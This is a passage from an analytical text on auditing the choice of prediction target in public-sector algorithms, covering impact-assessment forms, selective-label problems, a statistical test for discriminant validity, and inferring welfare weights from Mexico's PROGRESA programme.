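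The researchers checked each of the seven objections against each of the eight systems. They found concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. They attribute the weaker evidence partly to companies' secrecy. Because they chose the systems for their importance and available documentation, the sample can't show how often the flaws occur elsewhere, but it does support checking any new system against the same seven objections.

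Some of the objections also apply to the alternatives. If the district gave mentors to everyone who had missed 20 days of school, it would still be using a proxy, and students could still miss a few extra days to qualify. Wang and colleagues accept that simple categories have drawbacks, but defend them because people can understand and debate them. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, healthcare workers were among the first to get them, partly because of their risk and partly in recognition of their service. A ranking by risk of death would not have taken their service into account.

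The district could also hold a lottery among everyone who meets a basic standard, giving each of the 200 students a 50% chance. If mentoring all 100 West students would produce 10 extra graduates, the lottery would produce about 23 (18 at East and 5 at West), compared with 30 from choosing the 50 students at each school with the highest estimated benefit. That advantage of seven depends on the estimates being right. If they don't predict which students within a school will benefit, choosing by them will also produce about 23. A lottery would help the district find out, because it could compare the winners with the losers to see what mentoring achieves.

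### Two defences of written objectives

Two earlier works offer answers to this criticism. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A human official may conceal a motive or not know it. To build an algorithm, someone has to specify the outcome, the inputs and the training data, and an investigator with access to these can change one and see how the results change. They add that the law must require organisations to keep the records and let investigators examine them.

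They are right that a written objective exposes some choices. Anyone who saw the district's formula could ask why λ was 0.05, whereas a head teacher who favoured East might never have to explain it. But a formula doesn't list what it leaves out, and it exposes nothing if outsiders can't read it, as happened with the prompts at Veterans Affairs. A published category or lottery is also just as open as a published formula, and often easier to understand.

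Precision can also create political problems. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that public goals are often compromises between groups with competing aims, and so are hard to turn into a clear objective. Board members may all support mentoring "for students who need it" while disagreeing about how much West should get. Asking them for a number could end the agreement. The meeting may be difficult, but that isn't a good reason to let an analyst choose the number alone.

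In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies can use machine learning responsibly within existing law on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency. For example, when Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and an algorithm needs an objective precise enough to meet that standard. On due process, they apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, under which accuracy and low cost count in a system's favour.

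This is a good answer to the claim that machine learning in government is inherently unlawful. But a precise objective can satisfy the rule on delegation and still be the wrong one, so the argument doesn't answer Wang and colleagues, who argue that these systems often fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that justify them.

Wang and colleagues would demand less justification for a system that offers an opportunity than for one that imposes a burden, and less when the consequences are milder. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, has the same flaws or causes other serious harms. By those standards, the district could reasonably use its estimates to assign mentors if it set a minimum for West, met with each family, and had first shown in a trial that the estimates worked better than a lottery. A court using a similar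 model to jail people would need much stronger evidence. It could first try reminding defendants of their court dates, which reduces missed appearances without detaining anyone.

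## Auditing the choice of target from documents

An auditor can often spot a value missing from a model's target before any data are available, by comparing the laws behind the programme with the target's exact definition. Changing the target is also cheapest then, because the agency hasn't yet trained a model or signed a contract.

### A value-by-value audit

Suppose the school district that offers mentors also wants a model to predict which ninth-grade students may drop out, and plans to give mentors to the students the model scores highest. The auditor first lists the district's duties and the document each one comes from. The state's education law might require schools to help students learn and finish school. Disability and privacy laws add other duties. The school board has also promised to help both of its schools, to hear from families, and to avoid labeling students as failures.

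Next, the auditor writes down the target in enough detail that two people with the same records would give every student the same label. The vendor's brochure may advertise a model that predicts dropout, but the specification is that a student on the roll on October 1 is labelled 1 if they have no enrolment record in the district on October 1 of the next year, and 0 otherwise.

The auditor can try this definition on a few invented students, alongside other targets the district could have chosen.

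| Invented student | Not enrolled next October | No district diploma within four years | Misses 20 or more days this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to another state and graduates there | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attends every day, fails most courses, never graduates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attends well for two years, then leaves for a job | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses 30 days through illness, then graduates on time | 0 | 0 | 1 |

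The education law is meant to help the second and third students. The vendor's label is 0 for both of them and 1 for the first student, who moved and needs no help. The four-year label is right about the second and third students but wrong about the first, which the district could correct by checking transfers with the new school. But analysts can only train a model on four-year results from students who started ninth grade at least four years ago, and the schools may have changed since. Analysts would also need real data to learn how common each situation is, because these students are invented.

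The auditor then records whether the design includes each value in the objective, in a constraint, in a separate procedure or not at all. There must be a reason for leaving any value out.

| Value | Source | Place in the design | District's reason for an absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing school | Education law | Objective, through next year's enrolment | |
| Learning | Education law | Absent | A tutoring programme covers it |
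| Help for both schools | Board policy | Constraint: at least 25 mentors each | |
| Privacy | Privacy law | Constraint: no medical or police records | |
| Hearing from families | Board policy | Procedure: a meeting before the district confirms a place | |
| Fair access for disabled students | Disability law | Absent | The model doesn't use disability status |
| Not branding students as failures | Board policy | Absent | None |

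The first reason may be good, and the auditor can check it by asking whether the tutoring programme has room for a student who attends every day but fails. The reason about disability is weak, because the IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than others even though its software doesn't use race. The last row has no reason, so the district must supply one or change the design, for example by letting only counsellors see the scores. A lack of data can justify leaving a value out of the objective, but it can't justify leaving out a rule about who sees the scores, because that rule needs no data.

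Auditors also need to check entries that look complete. If the district lists family meetings as a procedure, the auditor should find out who will hold them, how much time those people have, and whether they can change a decision. The same review should cover the vendor's contract and any prompts, since either can change the system's objective in practice.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a similar record for cities that use AI to manage public space. Before designing the system, the city and its residents would agree on a charter that lists "non-objectives" as well as objectives, and on a register that marks which values are contested. Listing the non-objectives makes each omission a deliberate decision that people can dispute. The register would cover disagreements such as whether a high-school equivalency certificate counts as finishing school, which might divide the district's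 board.

An auditor working alone will miss some values, because laws and policies don't mention everything that matters to the people they affect. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) therefore advises government staff to talk to those people before adopting a system, partly to uncover false assumptions. Students at West School could have told the district that long bus journeys make them miss mentoring sessions.

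### What one would ask an oracle

The list of values shows what a target leaves out, but the auditor also has to judge how well the target measures the value it does include. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) outlines questions for this. Officials first describe the decision and what would make it a success. They then imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and write down what they would ask it. They do both before looking at which outcomes the agency records.

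Coston and colleagues give the example of a child protection hotline. A call screener might ideally want to know whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records contain two substitutes: whether somebody reports the family again within, say, six months, and whether the child is removed from home within two years, the one used in Allegheny County.

People sometimes report a family when no harm has occurred, and they don't report all the harm that does occur. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. But the agency can observe new reports for every family, whereas it sees removals only for families it has investigated. Neither substitute is better in every respect, so the officials have to explain their choice.

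They must also consider whether the decision changes the outcome. An investigation may lead to services that keep a child safe. A model trained on the results without allowing for this would rate such families as low-risk, and its ratings might lead screeners to ignore the families that investigations help most.

Other questions concern the features and the population. In the example, the training records run from 2015 to 2020, but in mid-2019 the law changed to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. The hotline now receives reports that nobody would have made during most of the training period. An auditor can find this mismatch from the statute and the data dictionary.

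For the dropout model, the district might ask the oracle, "Will this student leave without finishing unless we provide a mentor?" The word "unless" means the district wants to compare what would happen with and without a mentor, but its enrolment records show only one of those outcomes for each student.

One weakness of the method is that an oracle can give a perfect answer to a badly chosen question. An official who asks only about harm to children won't learn about the fear that investigations cause innocent parents. Coston and colleagues treat such concerns mostly as a separate matter of "value alignment" and argue that validity comes first, though they do ask whether the recorded outcome misses any of the stated goals. An auditor could go further by writing a question for the oracle about each row of the value table.

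The questions are an outline with hypothetical answers, and Coston and colleagues had not tested them with agencies. The researchers add that valid measurement alone can't justify using a model.

New Zealand's welfare ministry gives its analysts a shorter version. The Ministry of Social Development's *Data Science Guide for Operations* (2021) describes three common kinds of proxy target:

- a past decision that stands in for what the decision should have been
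- a payment or other indirect outcome that stands in for an event, such as receiving unemployment benefit for being unemployed
- an outcome within a fixed period that stands in for one that could happen much later

A child's removal from home, a patient's medical costs and five-year survival after a liver transplant are examples of each. Whenever analysts use a proxy, the guide requires them to document why they chose it, its limits and how it will affect the results. It also tells programme staff to consider solutions that don't involve analytics. These instructions are good for finding a bad measure but less useful for finding a value, such as family consultation, that no version of the target was meant to measure.

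### What official forms require

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment and release the final results before they put an automated decision system into production. The form, described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements.

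The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the full questions. Officials must say whether they considered a non-automated process and, if so, why they preferred automation. They must also describe any trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, which gives them a chance to mention a value the target leaves out. Another part covers procedure, including whether the system can produce reasons and whether clients can challenge a decision.

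No question on the form specifically requires officials to name the target variable or the targets they rejected. Officials describe the model and its output and explain why they chose the model, but they could answer "a decision tree that produces a risk score" without saying what the risk is. The form's question about proxies covers inputs that might reveal a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that indicates race, but not an outcome used in place of another outcome.

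Besides the ministry's guide, New Zealand has a general form for public agencies, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment questionnaire*. In it, officials explain how the algorithm serves the project's objectives and why it is better than the alternatives. A proper explanation of how it serves the objectives would have to mention the target, but a careless official could describe only the software.

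Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, that use certain high-risk systems to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) summarises the required contents: the context of use, the affected groups, the risks, and arrangements for mitigation and redress. An agency could complete all of this without naming the target or any alternative to it. A value the target leaves out would appear only if officials recognised the omission as a risk to someone's rights. The Act does require developers to document what a system is designed to optimise, but in a technical file meant for regulators.

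No agency has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet. The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes were in force by July 29. They moved the start date for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes decisions on public benefits, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 27 is in the third. Public authorities may have until August 2, 2030 for systems already on the market, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the proposal.

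EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But agencies are allowed to refer to their existing data protection assessments in it, and EDRi worries that this could narrow it to privacy. A privacy assessment can establish whether a school district may use attendance records, but not whether next year's enrolment is the right thing to predict.

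The Dutch government's Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote in 2021, comes closest to a value-by-value audit. Officials first explain why they want to use an algorithm by stating the goal, the public values that motivate the project, and the public values it might harm. Later they explain why they chose this type of algorithm over the alternatives. Because the goal is not the same as the label, an auditor would need to add the exact definition of the target.

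Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it and to record its intended purpose, expected benefit, data quality and potential impacts. An agency could give the purpose as "finding ineligible claims" without making clear whether the model's label marks claims that were wrong or claims where the claimant didn't answer a letter.

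### One completed form

A form's questions matter less if officials can answer them carelessly. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model for unemployment insurance. When the department receives new information about a claim, such as a record from an employer, an officer may need to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arrive each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained the model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the claimant's benefit rate. The department could then close old cases with no predicted change and give officers more time for the rest.

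The department answered that there were no trade-offs between clients and the programme. But a later answer describes the worst case as a person who should receive a higher rate but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. That person loses money so that officers can save time, which is a trade-off. According to the form, the model "accurately identifies claims with no change" at a rate of 90 percent. If this means that nine in ten of the claims it marks as unchanged are truly unchanged, then 1,000 of every 10,000 claims closed on that basis have the wrong rate.

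The form also contains enough information to question the target. The department wanted officers to concentrate on cases with a "significant impact", but the model's three categories record the direction of a change and not its size. A claimant owed another $2 a week gets the same label as one owed another $200. Predicting the amount would fit the stated aim better.

The department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions. Two of these were about why the system would have little effect on people's rights and freedoms, and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The department consulted nobody outside the federal government. The system received the lowest impact level, and the answer about trade-offs carried no points, so a more candid answer would not have changed the score.

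As safeguards, the department's officers checked a random sample of the cases marked as unchanged and recalculated any claim that the claimant asked about. But claimants who don't know that a correction is due have little reason to ask.

This is a single assessment, on an earlier version of the form, and others may be better. But it shows that a form can be completed and published without anybody having thought hard about the target. Publishing it still had some value, because anyone can now compare the answers and find the contradiction.

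### Advice for public auditors

National audit offices are better placed than most outsiders to audit the choice of target, because they can usually demand an agency's internal papers. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on machine learning, dated November 2020 (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). The UK's National Audit Office summarised the main risks in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*. Developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may not tell developers what they need. Agencies that buy a model from a company may not understand it well enough to maintain it or keep it lawful.

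An auditor doesn't always need technical expertise to find such problems. Beckstrom, who wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* as chief data scientist at the innovation lab of Norway's audit office, recommends first checking whether the agency has a clear goal. Auditors should also look for thorough documentation and a good explanation of why the agency chose its model. They can train other models and compare the results.

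That comparison can reveal a poor algorithm, but not a poor target if every model learns from the same label. The question about goals can also fail to reveal a poor target. "Reduce dropout" is a clear goal, but the vendor's label still leaves out students who leave after two years. An auditor should ask how the label is defined right after asking for the goal.

The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its own framework in 2021. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains that the framework covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning. An audit limited to trained models would not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's fraud findings.

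### Who set the goal

Even a thorough document audit may have no effect if nobody has the authority to change the target. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important AI audit to include a "power test" with four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest the decision. They warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance check and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval.

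Their first question covers most of what an audit of the target needs. To answer it, the agency would name who selected the objective, list the alternatives and the proxies, and explain why those proxies represent the social goal. In the school district, the answer might be that the vendor already had a model for next year's enrolment and nobody chose a target. The board would then know that it still has a decision to make, though the vendor's target may be good and the board could pick a worse one.

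The question about benefits and errors would cover burdens the agency shifts to other people, such as the time claimants spend finding old payslips. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should count these as part of a system's performance. Under the question about control, public contracts would guarantee access to documentation, change logs and independent testing.

Ragnedda and Ruiu's most demanding idea is that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before an agency uses it. Individual appeals usually don't allow this. A family can prove that an attendance record is wrong and still have no way to argue that the district should predict something else. It is hard to decide who speaks for a community, particularly when its members disagree, as the families at East and West might. Ragnedda and Ruiu think agencies could add the test to existing assessments and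 procurement reviews without creating a new regulator. Their article is a proposal and doesn't report a trial.

### Whether forms become box-ticking

Critics fear that agencies will treat impact assessments as paperwork. Coston and colleagues object that many checklists focus on whether a team has completed every step before release, a framing they call "deploy by default". Such a list makes it easy to dismiss concerns, because the team already assumes it will use the model. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares algorithmic assessments with older ones for the environment, privacy and human rights, warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical measures.

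It also matters who fills in the form. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they largely present the work as a technical job for individual practitioners, even when they call for wider participation. A data scientist can define next year's enrolment precisely, but has no authority to decide whether the district should care more about graduation or learning.

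Hiring outside auditors may not solve this. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, a study of new European and British laws on online platforms, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that traditional audit firms may standardise the work, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines may weaken it. Audits of government models are a different market, but an agency that buys a cheap, standard audit could easily get one that does not examine the choice of target.

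Some of these problems have practical remedies. A reviewer can reject any answer that would fit equally well under a different question, which would have caught the Canadian department's repeated paragraph. Coston and colleagues suggest an independent board, like those that review research on human subjects, but acknowledge that reviewers have their own biases and may be inconsistent. A board would need the power to send a project back, because otherwise the agency could ignore it.

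There is little public evidence that an official form has ever led an agency to change its target. The better-documented changes, such as the new label for the health care software and the IRS's audit pilots, followed studies that used data. These cases are easier to find, though, because the flawed systems were already in use. If filling out a form leads officials to drop a bad target during design, there will be no harm to study.

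The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, but they have to publish only the final results. If the form required the exact target and departments published both versions, anyone could see which departments had changed the target between the two.

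## Auditing the choice of target with data

An auditor can tell from the definition of the school district's dropout label that it misses students who attend every day but fail their courses. The auditor needs records to count these students and to find out how many would lose a mentor because of the label. With records, an auditor can rank the same people on a different target, test whether the scores predict something they shouldn't, or work backwards from the people an agency selected to the values its choices imply.

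### Ranking the same people on another target

The first method changes the target and keeps everything else the same. Suppose an analyst has the records of students who started ninth grade before the district offered mentors. The analyst trains one model to predict the vendor's label, which is whether a student has left by the next October, and another to predict whether the student fails to earn a diploma within four years. Both models use the same facts about each student. The analyst then uses each model to pick 100 students from 1,000 whose records were not in the training data. The results here are invented.

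| Among the 100 students picked | Model trained on next October | Model trained on four-year diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Left by the next October | 45 | 38 |
| No diploma within four years | 50 | 64 |
| Attend West School | 30 | 48 |

If 60 students are on both lists, the other 40 places depend on the label. Changing the label would miss seven students who leave within a year and reach 14 more who never finish. A school board can debate that trade-off without knowing how either model works.

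Both lists must be the same length, because the district has only 100 mentors. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) builds this kind of limit into the comparison, counting a model as good only if it fits the available resources. Two models might look equally accurate across all 1,000 students and still put different students in the top 100.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues gives a fuller procedure, which grew out of the team's work on health care software:

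1. Write down the ideal target and the actual one. A clinic may want to know who will skip an appointment by choice, for example, while its software predicts who will miss one for any reason, including having no way to get there.
2. Check whether people with the same score have the same average result on the actual target, whatever their group.
3. Replace the actual target with a measure closer to the ideal one, and compare the groups again at each level of the score. If the agency acts above a cutoff, compare the people above it.
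4. Repeat the comparison with other measures of the same thing.
5. Retrain the model on the better measure, leave the rest of the process alone, and run the comparison again.

A good result at the second step proves little, because the software that predicted health costs would have passed it, and its bias appeared only at the third step. For the fourth step, the researchers used laboratory results such as blood sugar, cholesterol and kidney function. At most scores, Black patients were sicker on most of these measures than White patients with the same score.

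An outside auditor can do the first four steps with only the scores, the outcomes and each person's group. Retraining also requires the model's inputs, which a vendor may refuse to share.

The right measure depends on the decision. The playbook team also worked with a hospital whose emergency department decided which patients should see a doctor quickly, partly by how many resources each was likely to use. A quick first look takes little effort, so missing a critically ill patient is much worse than checking a healthy one. Average accuracy gives these two mistakes equal weight. The team asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then searched the records for them. The existing system caught these conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients.

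No automatic check can replace the first step, because software can't find a mismatch with a purpose that nobody has written down. The alternative measure may have the same defect as the original. For example, a patient who rarely sees a doctor has low costs, but also few recorded diagnoses and no laboratory results. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes more generally that ordinary records can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Settling this may take a specially designed study.

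Two lists therefore show that the target matters, but someone still has to argue for one target over the other. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* treats the choice among defensible targets as a chance to make the results fairer. But an agency could use the same freedom to try ten targets and publish the one whose list it liked best. Requiring the agency to name the alternatives before seeing who was on each list would make this harder.

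### When an agency sees only the cases it chose

The school district knows what happened to every student, but many public bodies learn the outcome for only some of the people they make decisions about. Records of bail decisions and child removals both have this gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this problem, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses it in both settings.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that was exploring machine learning for decisions about very small loans. D'Amour could check whether a model was right to be stricter than the loan officers by looking at whether the borrowers it would have refused had repaid. The data couldn't show whether the model was right to be more generous, because the loans that the officers refused were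 never made.

Missing outcomes seriously complicate comparisons between targets, because a model trained on a new target is supposed to pick people whom the old process passed over. Imagine a benefits office that investigated 200 of 1,000 claims and found 100 of them wrong. An analyst then trains a model on a different target, and it also picks 200 claims. Investigators had already checked 120 of these and found 66 wrong, but nobody had checked the other 80. If none of the 80 is wrong, the new list contains 66 wrong claims, and if all of them are, it contains 146. The new model could therefore find far fewer wrong claims than the old process did, or far more.

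Analysts often fill such gaps by assuming that unchecked claims resemble checked claims with similar records. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that without some such assumption, nobody can calculate a model's average error for the whole population, or any differences between groups that depend on the missing outcomes. The assumption fails if investigators picked claims because of something they noticed but didn't record.

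A random sample removes the need for it. If the office investigates 40 of the 80 unchecked claims, chosen at random, and finds 24 wrong, it can estimate that about 48 of the 80 are wrong and that the new list contains about 114 wrong claims. A random sample of all claims is more useful, because analysts can use it to train and compare models for any target the investigators record. The IRS's random audits made the comparison of tax audit targets possible.

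The playbook describes a cheaper version. A health organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetics with high blood sugar. It trained a model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, then used it to score everyone else. A common approach is to train on all patients, which treats anyone without a test as healthy. The organisation planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. In early results, these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The kits would show whether the model was right about the patients who received them. To find out which patients the model had missed, the organisation would also need to send some kits at random.

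Random investigation burdens people whom nobody suspects, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. It is also inefficient when errors are rare. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 wrong ones, too few to compare several groups with any confidence. An office can instead investigate more of the claims that interest it and correct for this afterwards, as long as every claim had some known chance of selection.

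Random selection also doesn't fix a bad label. If the office counts every unanswered letter as a wrong claim, it will do so in the random sample too. And if the agency's action changes the outcome, as mentoring might, the agency has to choose at random who gets a mentor, not just whose outcome to look up.

The same goes for a tool that advises officials. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign cases to officials who see a recommendation or to officials who don't. Such a trial can measure exactly how much the recommendations change the quality of the officials' decisions, but it can give only a range for how well the software would do by itself, because the software might release people whom no official in the trial released.

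### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Sometimes an auditor suspects that a model is predicting something other than its stated target but has no better target to suggest. St George's Medical School in London withdrew an admissions program that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and members of racial minorities. Coston (2026) proposes a statistical test for checking such a suspicion in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The auditor names at least one permitted outcome, which the score may reasonably predict, and a forbidden one, which it shouldn't. The score passes if there is strong evidence that it predicts the permitted outcome better than the forbidden one.

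The forbidden outcome can be race or gender, but it doesn't have to be a personal characteristic. Doctors might want to check that a test for depression isn't just detecting chronic pain. A benefits office could test whether its score predicts wrong claims better than it predicts unanswered letters.

A score may well be related to the forbidden outcome for innocent reasons, so the test allows the score to contain some information about that outcome. The comparison has three stages.

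In **separate calibration**, the analyst uses cases not used in training to fit two curves, one that converts each score into a probability of the permitted outcome and another that does the same for the forbidden outcome. A score of 7 out of 10 might become a 60 percent chance of re-arrest and a 30 percent chance of being under 25. Without this stage, a score could appear to contain no information about age only because its developers had scaled it to predict re-arrest.

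**Paired losses.** For each person in a further set of cases, the analyst measures how far each probability was from what turned out to be true. One common measure, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Take a person for whom both outcomes are true, with a probability of 0.6 for the permitted outcome and 0.9 for the forbidden one:

permitted: −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.51

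forbidden: −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11

A smaller loss means a better prediction, so this person counts against the model. The difference, forbidden minus permitted, is about −0.4.

To test the model, the analyst ranks everyone's differences from smallest to largest, ignoring the sign, then gives each rank the sign of its difference and adds up the results. If two other people have differences of 0.2 and 0.9, the total is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. A positive total favours the model, but with three people it could easily be luck. The model passes only if a total this high would be unlikely for a model that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted one. The usual limit for that probability, called the p-value, is 0.05.

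With several permitted outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses for all the outcomes for each person and checks where the loss for the forbidden outcome tends to fall. An analyst who tests several models or forbidden outcomes must meet a stricter limit, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

The analyst needs only the scores and both outcomes for the same people, not the model's code, its inputs or a true measure of the goal.

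### Law students and Florida defendants

Coston tried the test on a model that used law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The forbidden ones were gender and race, which the data recorded only as white or non-white.

The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and the best predicted for only 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, and it failed too. Both models would have passed for race without the separate calibration.

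The 91 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. After calibration, a score that contains no information would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and about a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. For a white student, the loss would be 0.07 on race and 0.69 on grades. The score would therefore predict race better than first-year grades for the 93 percent of students who were white.

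Another of Coston's results suggests that this is a real problem. The model also failed when the forbidden outcome was a high family income, which applied to about 8 percent of applicants. It ranked students by income barely better than chance (0.54, where 0.5 is chance). Yet for 92 percent of students, its loss after calibration was lower for income than for grades. Coston calibrates each outcome separately to stop differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but calibration doesn't remove the distortion. An auditor could reduce it by measuring how much better the score predicts each outcome than giving everyone the average probability does.

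The ranking measure gives better evidence for concern about race, because a lopsided outcome doesn't inflate it in this way. The first model scored 0.89 for race, compared with 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades, which it was built to predict. The model designed to hide race scored 0.64 for race, about the same as it scored for passing the bar. It therefore gives much less reason for concern than the first model, although both failed the same test.

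Coston also tested COMPAS, the risk tool from the Florida dispute, with re-arrest within two years as the permitted outcome and being under 25 and being Black as the forbidden outcomes. COMPAS passed neither test. The p-value for age was close to 1. For race it was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 for two tests. If Coston had tested only race, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

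A narrow miss like this doesn't show that COMPAS predicts race instead of re-arrest. Coston treats every failure as inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a difference. COMPAS misses by a wide margin on age, but that may partly reflect the same imbalance as the law school results, since only 31 percent of even the highest-scoring quarter of defendants were under 25. If a model fails, Coston advises the auditor to collect more data and, if it still fails, to reconsider the target and perhaps the whole project. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the audit.

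Passing the test shows only that the score predicts the permitted outcome better than one named alternative. The permitted outcome may itself be a poor measure of the goal. A model could predict arrests far better than it predicts race or age and still misjudge who commits offences, because arrests depend on where people live. The COMPAS data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use such scores to decide whom to release. The test can't detect a forbidden outcome unless the auditor names it.

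### Inferring weights from who gets help

The third method infers an agency's weights from its choices. In the mentoring example, a board that gave 75 places to East School and 25 to West acted as though a difference of one place between the schools was worth between 0.02 and 0.1 of a graduate. An auditor can calculate this even if the board never discussed a weight. Every allocation implies weights, including one that seems to have none. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that maximising a plain average implies a view of how value should be distributed, because it counts everyone's gains equally.

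To infer a weight, an auditor has to know how much each person would gain. Suppose an agency can help one of two families. The first would gain 10 units and the second 4. If the agency picks the second family, it acts as though a unit for that family is worth at least 2.5 times a unit for the first. If it picks the first, it might value the two families equally or even the first somewhat less. So an agency that often picks members of one group doesn't necessarily favour them, because they may benefit more.

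*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops this idea into a method and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. The programme paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20, if their children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. They introduced the programme in stages, with 320 randomly chosen villages starting in 1998 and another 186 in 2000, so researchers could compare families already receiving the money with similar families still waiting for it.

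The first step uses that comparison to estimate how much each kind of household gained in three ways: spending on consumption, fewer days of sickness among young children, and fewer missed school days. The second step assumes that officials ranked households by a value of this form, give or take some random error:

value of helping household i = w(xᵢ) × (a + Σⱼ βⱼ Δvᵢⱼ)

Here Δvᵢⱼ is the household's estimated gain on outcome j, and βⱼ is the importance of that outcome. The constant a is the value of giving the money regardless of its measured effects. The welfare weight w(xᵢ) is how much that household's gains count under the policy, given characteristics such as its income, its size and whether its head is indigenous. A computer searches for the weights that best reproduce the actual ranking.

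The search also requires assuming that some characteristics changed what a household gained but did not directly affect its welfare weight, meaning how much officials valued that gain. Otherwise, favouritism could explain any ranking, whatever each household gained. The researchers made this assumption about the exact mix of ages and sexes in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did care about one of those details, the estimates would be wrong.

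PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above similar households that weren't indigenous. But indigenous households also gained much more, and once the researchers allowed for this, the implied weight on them was about 17 percent lower. Poorer, larger and less educated households had higher weights.

The finding about indigenous households is fragile. An earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), concluded that the programme had given these households a lower weight, by an estimated 11.7 percent. The 2025 version concludes only that it did not give them a higher one, and even that depends on the analysis. The main estimate counts a 10 percent rise in spending as equally valuable to every household. The weight on indigenous households became positive when the researchers counted pesos instead, and also when they used only whether a household qualified and ignored its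 place in the ranking. The finding that the raw ranking exaggerates how much the policy favoured these households holds up better.

The researchers estimate that about 55 percent of the programme's implied value came from giving the money, 45 percent from higher consumption, and less than 1 percent from health and schooling. PROGRESA's policy documents had stressed the health and education of poor children. However, the money had almost no average effect on missed school days among the families studied, and the weights on health and schooling are imprecise, so the small share is weak evidence that officials ignored their own goals.

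The weights are inferred from the allocation and may not match what anyone intended. Officials built the poverty score to identify poor households, before they could have known who would gain most. An auditor can't use the result to prove a motive, but can show it to officials and ask whether they accept it. In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 429 Mexican residents, who on average valued children's health more than the policy's weights implied.

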